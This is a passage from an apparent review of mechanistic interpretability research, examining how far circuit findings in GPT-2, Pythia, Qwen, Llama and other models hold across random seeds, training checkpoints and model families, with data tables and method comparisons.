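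Developers risk adjusting a method until it returns the published heads. ACDC, for example, requires choosing a threshold, a measure of success and replacement values, and Conmy and colleagues found its results very sensitive to such settings. Settings that work for IOI may not suit a task that relies more on MLPs or uses hundreds of heads. Errors in the published circuit make this worse, because a method that found the extra activity behind the model's mistakes would score lower for including components that the published circuit omits.

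AI systems that do interpretability research add another problem, because they may have been trained on the published answers. Haklay and colleagues built a research agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain the parts of known circuits, including the IOI circuit. Its explanations seemed competitive with the experts', but the model showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task and could guess other findings from superficial cues.

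The experts weren't always right either. A published analysis had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the head gave its highest attention to the previous token in only 42% of 150 ordinary passages. An agent that described the head correctly could have lost marks.

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't depend on the published answer. It is based on whether components described as having the same role can replace one another inside the model. They present it as a first step that addresses only some of these problems. A simpler precaution is to develop a method on IOI and then test it on a circuit that wasn't used to tune it, but researchers have few well-studied circuits to hold back.

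## How much do models trained the same way differ inside?

Nearly everything researchers know about the IOI circuit comes from one trained model, OpenAI's GPT-2 small. The least demanding test of whether such a finding generalises is to train the same design again from a different random seed. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* because they assumed that a new seed is the smallest change anyone can make to a model. If two networks that differ only in their seed turn out very different inside, networks from different companies will probably differ at least as much.

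Nobody expects a head to have the same number in every training run. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the parameters of two heads in the same layer leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. One of the name movers in OpenAI's file is head 6 of its layer, but it could have had any other number in that layer. Every run may still produce a head that does the same job, at about the same depth and at about the same point in training, and about the same number of heads may share the work.

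Retrained models also differ somewhat in behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues gave multiple-choice science tests to Pythia models of the same size trained from different random seeds. The models had similar accuracy but often got different questions right. Their agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This complication mostly doesn't arise with the IOI task, because nearly every run gets nearly every prompt right.

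### Counting the heads that carry the answer

*The price of knowing how a network computes* measures how many attention heads carry the answer to an IOI prompt. Each test uses two prompts that differ only in the repeated name. In the base prompt John gives the drink, so the answer is "Mary". In the donor prompt Mary gives it, so the answer is "John". The researchers use activation patching at the last token of the base prompt, swapping in a chosen set of heads' outputs from the donor prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then scores "John" above "Mary". For a set of heads *S*,

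μ(*S*) = share of prompt pairs on which swapping *S* succeeds

and the smallest sufficient set is the smallest *S* for which μ(*S*) is above 90%.

This set is much smaller than the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, which covers the whole route from the names to the output, because a sufficient set only has to carry enough information to switch the answer while the rest of the model keeps running. In GPT-2 small it is three of the four S-inhibition heads. This fits the original account, since those heads direct the name movers to one name or the other.

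The researchers also tested five retrained networks with the GPT-2 small architecture. In each of the six networks, they took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tried all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 prompt pairs. They then tried each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of heads, in case a smaller set lay outside the 14.

| Network | Accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
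|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 | 2 |

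GPT-2 small needs three attention heads and each of the five retrained networks needs two, although all six networks are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. In each retrained network, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads works.

The training recipe is at least as likely as the seed to explain the difference between three heads and two, because the five retrained networks share a recipe and all need two. They come from a Stanford project called Mistral, which is unrelated to the French company. Stanford trained them on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's unpublished data. They also divide the attention scores in each layer by the layer's number, which GPT-2 small doesn't do. Only one network was trained OpenAI's way, so nobody can say whether a second would also need three heads.

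The heads sit at fairly consistent depths. Each of the five pairs has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, counting from zero. Head 8.6 appears both in GPT-2 small and in the network from seed 343, but this is a coincidence, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. The swap test also doesn't show what each head does, so the retrained pairs may or may not work by the S-inhibition that Wang and colleagues described.

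### Ten runs of Pythia-160M

Pythia gives a cleaner comparison, because its ten runs at 160 million parameters differ only in random seed. The researchers applied the same test to all ten, with 1,000 prompt pairs for each task. They tested each of the 144 heads individually and used a search to propose larger sets. In the four runs where the search found no sufficient pair of heads for IOI, they checked every possible pair of heads.

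| Run | IOI accuracy | Best single head on IOI | Heads needed for IOI | For verb agreement | For pronoun gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0% | 28.9% | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Seed 1 | 98.1% | 86.5% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 2 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 3 | 90.6% | 75.4% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 4 | 98.6% | 27.7% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Seed 5 | 98.4% | 23.6% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 6 | 98.9% | 61.4% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
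| Seed 7 | 98.5% | 67.3% | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Seed 8 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 9 | 96.0% | 88.9% | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Two of the runs need only one head for IOI, four need two, and three need three. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set the search found has five heads. No pair is enough in that run, but the search could have missed a set of three or four, so five is an upper limit.

That run is the original, which researchers have downloaded as "Pythia-160M" since 2023. Anyone who worked out how it does IOI would have described the least typical of the ten runs, and could not have known that until the other nine came out in 2025.

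The success rate of the best single head ranges from 23.6% of prompts (seed 5) to 99.4% (seed 2). Accuracy doesn't explain this range, since seeds 5 and 8 are within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, yet seed 8's best head succeeds on 97.8% of prompts.

The runs differ on the other tasks too. The search found sets of two to four heads for making a verb agree with its subject ("The teacher near the doctors" is followed by "is", not "are") and for choosing between "she" and "he" after a name. A run that needs few heads for one task may need more for another, as seeds 5 and 7 show. Every run needed many more heads for induction, the continuation of repeated text. Four runs needed twelve, and the other six needed more than twelve.

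Small differences in accuracy can't fully explain this variation. The same researchers trained 30 tiny recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached perfect accuracy, but their answers depended on two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

### Changes during training and between sizes

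The set of heads can also change within a single run, long after the model has learned the task. The researchers followed the original Pythia-160M through 28 earlier checkpoints. From step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000, its accuracy on IOI stayed between 94% and 100%, but the success rate of its best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set found changed size twelve times between successive checkpoints and ranged from one head to five. A researcher studying an intermediate checkpoint could have reported that one head carries the answer.

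Across all ten runs and four tasks, 161 pairs of successive checkpoints had accuracies within two percentage points of each other. The size of the smallest set changed in 66 of these pairs, while the head with the largest average effect changed in only 21.

The number of heads needed doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size. *The price of knowing how a network computes* also covers instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which had to complete prompts such as "The capital of France is". Three sizes did this with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models each needed exactly three heads, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two. The study has only one network per size, so it can't separate the effect of size from chance, and the counts vary more than this between Pythia runs of the same size.

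### Heads that form on schedule but in different layers

Timing turns out to be much more repeatable. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the previous token, which supply induction heads with the information they need. The study covers the nine extra seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 36 runs. Trott gave the models ten English stories and scored each head *h* on every sentence by

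*R*<sub>*h*</sub> = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ *A*<sub>*h*</sub>(*i*, *i* − 1)

where *n* is the number of tokens, *A*<sub>*h*</sub>(*i*, *i* − 1) is the weight that the head assigns from token *i* to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A score of 1 would mean that the head looked only at previous tokens.

In all four sizes, the highest-scoring head began to specialise at around step 1,000, after the model had seen roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the number of training steps explains 95% of the variation in the top score across all 36 runs. Trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more abruptly, and their top heads reached higher scores.

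The location of the heads varied much more. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has six layers, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, the middle layers tended to have the highest scores, but Trott found little consistency beyond that.

The agreement in timing is impressive, but the test could have missed differences between runs for two reasons. Trott tracked the best head at each checkpoint, which could be a different head each time, so the curves show only when some head specialised. The early checkpoints are also spaced at roughly doubling intervals, so two runs whose heads formed at steps 600 and 950 would look the same. All 36 runs share one learning-rate schedule and batch size too, so the shared timing may be due to Pythia's training recipe more than to language models in general. Trott also acknowledges measuring only where the heads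 attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

A related study, *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025), did include a causal test. It examined how Pythia models handle ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Rivière and Trott measured the distance between a model's two vectors for each word, and how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings in the standard 14-million-parameter model, compared with 52% in the 410-million-parameter model.

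The researchers then looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. In the 14-million-parameter model, they found two, both in layer 3, and disabled them by zeroing the matrices that control their attention. The model kept about 21 percentage points less of its original performance than when they disabled other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, disabling six candidate heads had very little effect, perhaps because other heads do some of the same work.

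The researchers repeated only the attention and performance measurements on the nine extra seeds of the 14-million-parameter model. In every run, attention to the helpful word rose most sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest attention head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

The two studies may be describing some of the same heads, because in phrases like "friendly lamb" the helpful word is also the previous token. This result may therefore not be independent confirmation of the one for previous-token heads. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in the standard model attended mainly to "of". The other still attended to "friendly", so at least part of the mechanism is more specific than attending to the previous token.

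They also saw responsibility shift from one head to the other during training, which they call "passing the baton". Disabling one head did more harm early on, and disabling the other did more harm later. This fits the changes in the smallest sufficient sets for IOI, where heads joined and left the sets while accuracy stayed high.

### Neurons and attention patterns

Individual neurons are even less repeatable than heads, at least by the usual measure. Gurnee and colleagues compared five retrained versions each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, all from the Stanford project. For each neuron, they looked for the neuron in each of the other four runs whose activity correlated best with it over 100 million tokens.

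With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will always match fairly well by luck. To correct for this, they mixed the neurons in each layer at random, found the best match among the mixtures, and subtracted its correlation:

excess correlation = best match among real neurons − best match among random mixtures

They averaged this difference over the four comparison runs and called a neuron universal if the average was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but was 4.2% in GPT-2 small, a gap that surprised the researchers.

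The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Some responded to a particular letter, others to medical text or to a comma in the previous token. A neuron with a good match in one run generally had a good match in all of them, so these matches are unlikely to be due to chance.

Two networks could represent the same concept with different combinations of neurons, so a low share of universal neurons doesn't mean that 95% or more of what the networks learned was different. Dictionary features would be more natural units to compare, but they change with the random seed used to train the dictionary, so a mismatch could come from the networks or the dictionaries.

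Neurons that do recur across models seem to persist through training and to matter for the models' predictions. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that these "universal" neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% remained universal at later checkpoints. Disabling universal neurons significantly worsened the models' predictions.

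The broadest evidence on attention heads comes from *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026). They trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with 50 runs of each configuration for models of two to eight layers and five for the 12-layer GPT-2 small design. They compared each head's full table of attention weights on each of 100 prompts with those of the heads in the same layer of another run, and picked the most similar head. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of these best matches was close to 1 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth.

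The middle layers were the least stable in most of the deeper models. That is a problem for circuit research, which often finds its most interesting heads there. But part of this lower stability may come from the measure. Heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours, so almost any of them makes a good match, while heads in the middle layers are more distinctive and have fewer possible matches. The scores also fell as prompts got longer, so the score of 0.70 isn't a fixed property of the layer.

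In deeper layers, removing a less stable head tended to damage the model's predictions more than removing a more stable one, though the correlations were small and noisy.

Bali and colleagues also trained a second set of models with AdamW, a version of the standard training algorithm that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. This made heads clearly more repeatable in the 8- and 12-layer models and hardly affected how well the models predicted text. A developer's routine choice of training algorithm can therefore affect how well a finding about heads carries over to the next run. This is another reason to be cautious when comparing OpenAI's GPT-2 small with the Stanford networks.

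The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. The researchers used a different similarity measure for it, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, but other work suggests the same. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes to read seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech and sentiment, from the Pythia runs. The probes did about equally well on every seed of a given model size. *Embryology of a Language Model* similarly found that, across four runs of a very small model, the heads' responses to different kinds of token followed the same overall pattern but differed in the details.

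### How much depends on the threshold?

Counting heads requires a cut-off, and 90% is only a convention. At any cut-off from 50% to 90%, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of its five retrained counterparts needs two. At 95%, GPT-2 small needs four, while three of the retrained networks need two and the other two need three. GPT-2 small therefore needs the most heads at all of these cut-offs, but whether the retrained networks match one another depends on which cut-off is used.

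The Pythia counts depend more on the choice of threshold than the Qwen result does. One head is enough in two Pythia runs at the 90% threshold, but it would be enough in four at 85% and in only one at 98%. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model needs one head fewer than the other two Qwen models at 50%, 90% and 95%.

A threshold can also make a small drift look like a reorganisation. In the Stanford network from seed 21, the best pair of heads succeeded on 95.8% of prompts at step 200,000, dipped to about 94% and ended at 96.3%. The smallest set that meets a 95% threshold therefore grows from two heads to three and shrinks back to two, while a pair is enough throughout if the threshold is 90%. Some of the twelve changes in the original Pythia run are probably small drifts like this, but the fall of its best head from 93% to 29% is far too large to be one.

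Results close to the threshold also take more tests to confirm. Each halving of the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number needed. *The price of knowing how a network computes* reports how many swaps it took to confirm each network's set size as an upper limit, with at most a 5% risk of accepting a false claim. The median was 391 swaps for the network from seed 81, whose best pair succeeds on 97.5% of prompts, and 93,916 for GPT-2 small, whose best three heads only just pass at 90.5%.

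Most circuit papers use far fewer prompts. When the researchers simulated the usual practice of estimating success on 100 prompts, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted such claims 16% of the time. Some differences between published circuit sizes could therefore come from the sample of prompts rather than the networks.

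The neuron results have the same weakness. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled point at which a neuron becomes universal, and a cut-off other than 0.5 would change the share of neurons counted as universal.

Publishing the success rate for each number of heads, as in the table for GPT-2 small, avoids most of the problem. The best head succeeds on 99.4% of prompts in one model and 23.6% in another. That gap doesn't depend on any threshold, and it is the strongest evidence that retraining changes how a model divides up a task. A claim such as "three heads carry the answer" should therefore be read as describing one trained model. Claims that some head attends to the previous token, or that such heads form early in training, have held up much better, although the evidence for them comes mostly from Pythia and mostly concerns attention patterns.

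Researchers now have little reason to leave this question unanswered for small models. Finding the sufficient sets for one task in one Pythia-160M checkpoint took 6 to 26 seconds on a laptop GPU, so repeating it on the final checkpoints of all ten runs would take less than five minutes.

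## Do findings from the standard models hold in other model families?

Changing the model family alters much more than changing the random seed. GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models differ in training text, vocabulary and architecture. For example, GPT-2 learns a vector for each position in the text, while Llama encodes position by rotating vectors inside its attention heads. In Pythia, the attention heads and MLP in each layer run in parallel, so the MLP can't use the output of those heads.

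Model families differ in developer, data and design all at once, so a failed replication is hard to explain. A successful one is stronger evidence than a match between random seeds of the same model, because the finding held despite those differences. The strength of the evidence also depends on what the researchers compared, since finding heads with a familiar attention pattern in a second family is much easier than showing that they take part in the same steps of the computation.

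### Induction heads and successor heads

Induction heads, which continue repeated text, have some of the widest support. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) connected them with in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. It measured this improvement as

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. The loss is lower when the model predicts a token better, so a more negative score means more improvement.

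That study found that induction heads form after a model has seen roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens, whatever its size. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found much the same in Pythia. In most of the models it examined, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) looked for induction heads in three sizes of GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo-125M, an older EleutherAI model. The researchers fed each model repeated blocks of random tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token that came after the current token's earlier appearance. The five highest-scoring heads were in layers 5 to 7 of 12 in GPT-2 small, layers 16 to 22 of 36 in GPT-2 large, and layers 6 to 8 of 12 in GPT-Neo. Two of the five in GPT-2 small, heads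 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the published IOI circuit.

The attention pattern carries over to other models more clearly than the heads' causal importance does. When the top induction heads in GPT-2 medium and large were disabled, the rest of the network largely compensated. In GPT-Neo, disabling randomly chosen heads from the same layers did 97.1% of the possible damage, so the test couldn't show that the induction heads mattered more than others. The researchers treat the GPT-Neo result as a caveat and don't count it as evidence.

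Successor heads have a more exact definition. They turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, first found them in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1.4B. They tested a head on a token *t* by calculating

scores = *W*<sub>U</sub> *W*<sub>OV</sub> MLP<sub>0</sub>(*W*<sub>E</sub>*t*)

Here *W*<sub>E</sub> turns the token into a vector, MLP<sub>0</sub> is the first layer's MLP, *W*<sub>OV</sub> gives the head's output when the head attends only to that token, and *W*<sub>U</sub> converts that output into a score for each vocabulary entry. For "Monday", the head passes if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. Gould and colleagues ran the test on eight kinds of sequence, including the numbers 1 to 200, months and letters, and called a head a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens.

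"Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads In The Wild" found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models, from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The test uses the head's parameters and a fixed list of tokens, so the choice of prompts can't skew comparisons between families.

A closer study of Pythia 1.4B showed how its successor head represents numbers. A dictionary for the first MLP contained features for a number's last digit, so "2", "32", "February" and "second" shared a feature. When the researchers subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth", as it would after "seventh". This arithmetic worked less well for months than for numbers and failed for days and letters. Gould and colleagues report similar number representations in other models.

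"Successor Heads" shows that several model families have attention heads that can increment, but it analyzes their behavior on ordinary text only in Pythia 1.4B. There, predicting the next item in a sequence accounted for 38.2% of the head's measured benefit. The head also helped to complete acronyms, which has little to do with counting. The paper therefore doesn't establish that the heads in different families do the same range of work. Researchers have also found a similar mechanism for refusing requests in many chat models.

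### The IOI circuit outside GPT-2 small

Researchers have studied the IOI circuit in other models in more detail than any other circuit. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the original analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and about 345 million parameters. They used path patching on 1,000 prompts, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on all of them.

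GPT-2 medium uses the same main steps as GPT-2 small, but one important head behaves differently. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the score of "Mary", the right answer. In GPT-2 medium, the head with the largest direct effect on the logit difference, 19.1, instead attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John".

Merullo and colleagues also traced head 19.1's queries mainly to heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, which are mostly separate from the heads that influence the ordinary name movers. They suggest that a larger model may be better able to control the two kinds of head independently.

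Size can't be the whole explanation, because Tigges and colleagues found helpful copy-suppression heads in Pythia models, including Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small. There, both names already have high scores before these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the repeated name. GPT-2 small, the most closely studied model, is the exception among those compared.

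Tigges and colleagues studied the circuit in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They measured how much of each step the familiar heads account for:

share of a step = effect of disabling the familiar heads ÷ effect of disabling everything that could affect that step

For the step that directs the name movers, for instance, the S-inhibition heads were compared with all the heads that come before the name movers. Name movers and copy-suppression heads scored above 70%, and the other steps generally scored above 50%. The scores stayed fairly stable through training, even as individual heads changed function. Head 4.6 in Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task.

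A share of 50% leaves half of a step to other components. The researchers also counted a head only if it behaved like one of the known types, so they could easily have missed a new kind of head. The test shows that the steps from GPT-2 small are present in Pythia, but it doesn't fully explain how Pythia does the task.

The IOI circuit in Pythia-160M lacks the duplicate token heads that larger Pythia models have, but this difference may come from a single training run. Tigges and colleagues studied the original Pythia-160M, and *The price of knowing how a network computes* later found that the original needs more heads to carry the IOI answer than any of its nine retrained versions. Nobody appears to have checked whether those versions have duplicate token heads.

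Larger Pythia models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.72 for IOI and 0.9 for the greater-than task, in which a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Tigges and colleagues caution that all their models share an architecture and training recipe, and that harder tasks might allow more varied solutions.

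Merullo and colleagues also tested whether knowledge of the IOI circuit helps with another task. In Colored Objects, GPT-2 medium reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and must name the colour of one item. The circuit for this task shares 25 of its 32 heads with the IOI circuit, but the three S-inhibition heads and head 19.1 contribute little. When the researchers made these four heads suppress the wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The name movers responded as expected from the account of GPT-2 small. This is better evidence that the roles carry over than a matching list of heads would be.

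Newer studies cover more model families but compare them less. Seth and colleagues ran one circuit-finding method, without special tuning for any family, on IOI and the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Microsoft's Phi-2. They assessed each circuit within its own model, for example by comparing it with random sets of components. This can show that the method works in all six families, but not that the families share an algorithm.

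*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Much of the circuit for one prompt also appeared in the circuits for other prompts of the same task, and disabling the shared part hurt accuracy more than disabling a random set of equal size. At the level of individual neurons, each task depended much more on its own circuit than on another task's, but the neurons that recurred from prompt to prompt made up only a small fraction of each prompt's circuit. A list of neurons that describes one prompt well may therefore describe the task poorly, even within the same model.

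### Where do models look up facts?

The best-known disagreement between families concerns factual recall. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced recall mainly to MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", that token is at the end of "Tower". The finding became the basis of methods that change a stored fact by editing a few MLPs.

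Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested whether fact recall works the same way in 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of its R1 model. Each analysis used 100 factual statements that the model could already complete correctly.

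In the first test, causal tracing, the researchers add noise to the subject's vectors so that the model loses track of the fact. They then restore one component to its normal activity and measure

indirect effect = P(answer with the component restored) − P(answer with noise only)

In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs had the largest effect. In Qwen and the DeepSeek models based on it, early attention layers had unusually large effects. The paper concludes that Qwen recalls facts more through attention than through MLPs.

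The results of a second test look different. The researchers restored a state but kept either the attention output or the MLP output at its noisy value in the layers where that module's effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

| Model | MLP cut off | Attention cut off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 84% | 8% |
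| DeepSeek model based on Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 84% | 0% |

By this measure, Qwen looks very much like Llama. Choe and colleagues think the test underestimates attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is cut off. That might explain the low attention figure, but the MLPs still matter a great deal in Qwen.

They therefore tried a third test, replacing the outputs of five consecutive layers with zeros at the last subject token. They counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions closely matched words associated with the subject on Wikipedia. Blocking early attention substantially reduced this number in most Qwen models. But as with other tests that use zeros, some of the reduction could come from general damage to the model.

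The differences between families are also less clear than they first appear. Early attention had an important role in GPT-2 large under causal tracing, and in Llama 3.2 3B under the zeroing test. The larger DeepSeek models usually resembled the models they were built from, which suggests that further training mostly preserves the pattern, although results for the 7-billion-parameter version were inconsistent.

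Choe and colleagues couldn't find a design choice that explains the pattern. Qwen kept it even when every subject was a single token. Llama 3 and Qwen both have large vocabularies and groups of attention heads that share parameters, yet they gave different results. The pattern didn't correlate with MLP width or the number of heads either.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between families is smaller. It traced facts in four models, including Qwen, and found that the main site in all four was the early to middle MLPs at the last subject token. In Qwen, early attention also made a secondary contribution. A gradient-based test and a test that disabled MLPs supported the same location.

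*Too Late to Recall* (2025) also found a common pattern in every language model it tested, with one site in the early layers at the subject's tokens and another in the middle to late layers at the end of the prompt. Both MLPs and attention contributed at each site, so the study doesn't show which matters more in Qwen.

Together, these results suggest that early MLPs are important across model families and that early attention contributes somewhat more in Qwen. Choe and colleagues recommend targeting attention more than MLPs when editing facts in Qwen, but this seems premature given the later evidence.

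### Do models add numbers in the same way?

Papers on arithmetic describe three apparently different algorithms. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that models use a "bag of heuristics" made up of many neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern. For example, a neuron labelled as responding to results between 4 and 6 raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005".

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) instead describes a "Clock" algorithm in GPT-J, EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter model. The model represents a number as a point on a helix, which combines rotation with steady movement in one direction. To add 7 and 5 on a circle with ten positions, it adds their angles, 252 and 180 degrees, to get 432. That is the same position as 72 degrees, which represents 2, the last digit of 12. Circles with other periods and the linear part of the helix supply the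 rest of the answer.

The researchers found that MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and that MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert that helix into an answer. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters fitted the activations better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

They also found the answer helix in the other two models they tested, and concluded that all three use the Clock algorithm. But they worked out how the model's components carry out the algorithm only in GPT-J. The other two could produce the same helix through different steps, so the evidence that the models share a representation is stronger than the evidence that they share an algorithm.

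*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of MLP neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and reports them across a wide range of models and ways of splitting numbers into tokens. For 347 + 231, one group computes 7 + 1, another 4 + 3 and a third 3 + 2. This is surprising in Llama 3 8B, which encodes "347" as a single token and so never receives its digits separately.

A model that added digit by digit, as children learn to, would need to keep track of carrying a 1. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for an internal variable that tracks the carry. They found only a faint sign of it in Llama 3.1 8B, and their methods did no better than chance in Gemma 2 2B. The methods could have missed it, but the result is a reason to doubt that these models follow the schoolbook procedure.

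The three accounts may partly describe the same computation. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 could count as a heuristic, as part of a group for the units digit, or as a neuron that responds to one angle on a circle of ten positions. So different descriptions in different papers don't show that the models use different algorithms. To find out, researchers would have to apply all three analyses to the same models and see where the predictions conflict.

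Replications so far have mostly extended one explanation at a time to more models. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B uses a shared circuit for sums written as symbols, code and word problems, and that Llama 3.2 1B and 3B follow the same trends. All three are Llama models, so their agreement is mainly evidence that the finding holds across model sizes.

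*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compares model families on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. Circuits from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models were between 52% and 82% similar in structure. The researchers warn against calling such circuits universal because of the remaining differences.

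### Do circuit-finding methods rank the same way in each model?

Methods for finding circuits can also fail to carry over. Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on fixed models and tasks. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

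GPT-2 small can do only IOI, where it gets 92% right. It answers 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and none of the additions. Llama 3.1 8B gets 95% of the additions right but only 69% on IOI, the lowest score of the four models. That score is probably a poor measure of whether it can choose between the names, because the benchmark lets models generate text freely.

Mueller and colleagues focus on cases where a model can do the task, using 75% accuracy as a guide. IOI is the only task that covers all four models, so any comparison of rankings across all four relies on it.

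To score a method, they ask it for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. They measure each circuit's faithfulness as

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(empty))

where *m* is the logit difference and the empty circuit is the model with every component patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. The method's score is then the area between its faithfulness curve and the line at 1, so 0 is perfect. Using many sizes means that a method can't win because someone chose a convenient cut-off.

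Teams could then submit new methods to a public competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on private test prompts with names and objects that the developers hadn't seen. These are the IOI scores for several methods, where lower is better.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
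| Random selection | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| The same with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| The same with integrated gradients (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Selecting connections with consistent effects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Isolating whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | no result | no result |

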